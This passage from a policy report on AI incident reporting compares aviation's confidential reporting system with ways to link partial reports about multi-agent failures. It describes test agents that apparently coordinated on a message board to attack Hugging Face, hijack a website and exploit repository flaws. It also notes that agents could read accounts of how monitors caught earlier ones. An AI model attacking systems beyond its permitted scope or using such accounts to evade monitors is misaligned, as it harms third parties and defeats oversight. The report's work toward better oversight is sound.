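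OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on any of the claims as of mid-November.

The Commission's inquiries are at an earlier stage. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, it is still assessing the replies. It has asked how many incidents there were and whether they affected organisations in the EU. With a working reporting system, it would already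 have known both. A provider that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why public databases miss groups

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors group articles about the same event into one record. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. Both depend on what has already been published. Kumar and colleagues set a stricter standard for their registry of agent incidents, requiring a source they can retrieve and a quotation that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. They also note that finding many duplicate reports does not help estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

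This affects all AI incidents, but group failures more than most, because the first public account usually comes from someone who saw only one end of the event. The descriptions of the July attack changed like this:

| Date | Public account | What a database could have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face: an autonomous agent carried out the attack | One agent, operator unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI: agents built on two of its models did it during a test | Several agents, one operator |
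| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside inquiry: about 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack | A large group, its channel and its operator |

For almost six weeks, a careful editor would have had no grounds to classify the attack as the work of coordinating agents. Even the victim, Hugging Face, had to ask for details. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives in late July and urged them to release what they knew, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had given no date.

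Many events are never described by a second source. Mission Local mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which the public learned only months later from Reuters. If a company's agents merely crowd one another out of a queue, outsiders may notice nothing worth publishing. A database that records few group failures is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

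On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots had not trusted an earlier scheme run by the FAA. NASA's analysts may phone a reporter for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter and publish the rest in a database.

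Two legal protections make people willing to write. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days
- the violation was not deliberate
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
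- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

The FAA still records the violation, so the pilot escapes the punishment but not the finding.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is unusually well suited to events with several participants. After two aircraft come too close, both crews and the controller may each submit a report, and NASA combines their accounts into one record.

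The analogy has limits, though. A promise not to suspend a licence is valuable to a pilot, but AI developers mostly need no licence, so the protection would have to cover something else, such as civil penalties. Removing names also works less well when there are few reporters. Only a handful of companies could have filed a report about tens of thousands of agents running an unreleased model, and most readers would guess which one did. It can also be hard to tell whether an act was deliberate. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, but people did decide to let the test continue after an alert, and lawyers could dispute whether that was inadvertent.

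Anonymity also makes it harder to piece events together. Once NASA has returned the identifying slip, it cannot call the reporter when a matching account arrives a month later. A similar system for AI incidents could give each reporter a random code and post a notice when a related report comes in, so the reporter can decide whether to come forward. It would work best for employees and small operators, alongside mandatory reports from large developers. SB 53 already has a separate channel for certain employees to report risks.

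### When each organisation holds a piece

The July attack involved at least four companies, not counting OpenAI's outside advisers. OpenAI ran the agents and held their transcripts. JFrog makes the package repository software that the agents exploited, and OpenAI had told it about one flaw by 8 July. On 9 July an agent took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so Modal and its customer may have records of that step. Hugging Face had the traces on its own servers. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI knew that its tests were the source. On 15 July, nobody could have written a full account, and at least two of the companies did not know that they had evidence of the same incident.

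One company owned all the attacking agents, which made it easier to reconstruct what happened. The stock-figure example is harder because the 42 agents have five operators. The supplier can say that its agent published the number on the form and that the buyers overreacted. The buyers can say that they relied on a false listing, and the marketplace can say that its pricing agent responded to real orders. All of these accounts are right. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an incident may have several "realities" rather than a single truth, and each organisation's logs will tend to support its own account.

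An investigation may also cost each victim more than the incident did. Suppose it costs $5,000 to find out why the price of gloves rose. The first buyer, which lost $8,000, might pay for that, but the other two, which lost $4,800 and $3,200, would not. If forty companies had run one purchasing agent each, each would have lost $400 and none would have investigated, although their combined loss was more than three times the cost of an investigation.

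Reid and colleagues say that no single organisation's controls can reach such failures. A company can fix its own agent, but it has no right to see another organisation's logs. If the organisations are in different countries, it may also be unclear which authority could demand the logs.

### Three ways to join the pieces

The simplest remedy is a shared incident identifier. Whoever notices the problem first creates a long random number and includes it in every message about the incident. Everyone who files a report includes it too. This takes almost no effort and would let a regulator merge three reports of one event without guesswork. But the identifier reaches only organisations that already know about one another.

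If each party had to notify its counterparties, more of those involved would learn of an incident. The clerk who found the wrong stock figure would have to tell the marketplace, which would have to tell the three buyers. European privacy law already requires a company that handles personal data for another to tell that other company about a breach without undue delay. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to inform the provider of a serious incident, once those rules apply. SB 53 has no similar duty, so a developer could meet the law's reporting deadline without ever telling the company its agents had broken into.

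An organization cannot notify the other party to an incident without knowing who it is. Hugging Face could not have notified OpenAI on 13 July because it did not know whose agents were involved. Such cases would require a central body that receives partial reports and looks for matches among them.

Matching reports is hard because even 1,000 reports form 499,500 possible pairs. If two unrelated reports resemble each other in date, product and type of harm one time in 1,000, the body will find about 500 false matches. If it looks instead for a rare detail that two unrelated reports share only one time in a million, such as an order number or the fingerprint of a file, it will find about one false match every two years, assuming 1,000 reports a year. The body therefore needs exact identifiers from the logs more than long descriptions. In July, the rare details were an outside account and some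 stolen logins that appeared in both companies' investigations. If OpenAI had filed a report on its broken repository on 5 July, that report would have contained neither.

Missing reports are the other weakness. Suppose each of the five organisations in the glove example has a 50% chance of reporting, independently of the others. All five will report only 3% of the time. At least two will report 81% of the time, which gives the body reports to match. But the supplier, the only one with the original error, will be missing half the time. If the body may ask any organisation named in a report for its records, it can start from a single report, and it will receive at least one 97% of the time.

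| Remedy | Wrong stock figure | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | Helps once the clerk tells someone | Helps only after 20 July |
| Duty to notify counterparties | Reaches all five organisations | Hugging Face has nobody to notify, but OpenAI would have to tell everyone affected |
| Central matching | Works if reports name the listing or the orders | Works once both companies report the same account or logins |

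These remedies complement one another, but the order in which governments introduce them matters. An identifier and a duty to notify need no new institution and would settle cases like the gloves. A central body is worth its cost mainly for attacks and for harm on the open internet, where the parties are strangers. It also needs the power to demand records, or it will collect partial reports that it cannot complete.

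### Cost, liability, secrecy and attackers

Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report later, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. For large developers, this answers most of the objection companies will raise, that reporting takes staff away from containing the incident. A small company with one rented agent should probably only have to keep its logs and answer questions.

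Liability is a more serious worry. California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 losses of control that the company had disclosed to the attorney general, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that voluntary reporting exposes companies that report to more scrutiny than those that don't. Mandatory reporting removes that disadvantage, at least among companies that comply. A law could also bar the use of a report's text as proof of fault but keep the underlying logs available to courts. Victims would keep their claims, and companies would gain nothing by making their reports vague. This protection should not cover late or knowingly false reports.

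Some details of an incident should stay confidential, because developers want to protect their models and sellers must not learn one another's pricing rules from an incident file. But a report can only help prevent incidents if someone reads it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what an agency may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of models, since it may be the federal government that has to act. They add that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. It would be reasonable to publish the mechanism, the channel and the type of harm, and to keep prompts, prices and customers' names for investigators.

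The reports would also interest attackers, because they would describe flaws that companies have not yet fixed. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues pointed to leaks and to attacks on the reporting system itself. The body could delay publication until a repair is ready and store fingerprints of logs while the companies keep the originals, so that a thief would get little. Agents could read published reports too. Some of OpenAI's agents read the paper behind their test, and future agents could likewise read an account of how a monitor caught earlier ones, so such details belong in the confidential part.

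### A specimen report on the wrong stock figure

Suppose that a duty to notify exists and that the marketplace files the report on behalf of all five organisations. On Monday the first buyer could have reported only that the price of gloves had risen by 25% for no apparent reason. By Friday, with records from the others, the report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | GLV-7Q2M-58, full report, Friday |
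| Summary | A wrong stock figure led 40 purchasing agents to double their orders, and a pricing agent then raised the price |
| Agents and operators | One stock agent (supplier), 40 purchasing agents (20, 12 and 8 at three buyers), one pricing agent (marketplace). Five operators, models from two developers |
| Relation between the agents | Buyers and sellers with separate tasks. The buyers' agents never contacted one another |
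| Channel | The public stock listing, version 58, then the marketplace's order records |
| Mechanism | Main: spreading error. Secondary: clash, because the buyers' orders raised the price for all of them |
| Timeline | Monday 9:00: the listing shows 1,200 boxes instead of 12,000. By 9:40: the agents have ordered 8,000 boxes instead of the usual 4,000, and the price rises from $8 to $10. Wednesday: a clerk notices the error. The first buyer's clock ran three minutes slow, and these times allow for that |
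| Evidence held | Supplier: Monday's form and all versions of the listing. Buyers: instructions, orders and the version each agent read. Marketplace: all 40 orders and the price change |
| Evidence missing | Why the warehouse counted in cartons. The purchasing agents' written reasoning, which two buyers consider confidential |
| Harm | $16,000 overpaid ($8,000, $4,800 and $3,200), and 4,000 boxes that the buyers would not otherwise have ordered that week. No injuries |
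| Containment | On Wednesday the supplier corrected the listing and the marketplace returned the price to $8. A person now approves price rises above 10%. The parties have not agreed on refunds |
| Confidence that interaction was the cause | High |

The last entry is supported by arithmetic as well as by the order of events. The pricing agent could raise the price by 25% only if demand doubled. If one purchasing agent had doubled its order, the total would have risen from 4,000 boxes to 4,100, and if all 20 of the first buyer's agents had done so, it would have risen only to 6,000. Doubling the total took all 40 agents, which had all read the same listing. The marketplace could check the remaining step, that the doubled total raised the price, by giving its pricing agent a total of 4,000 boxes and seeing whether the price stays at $8.
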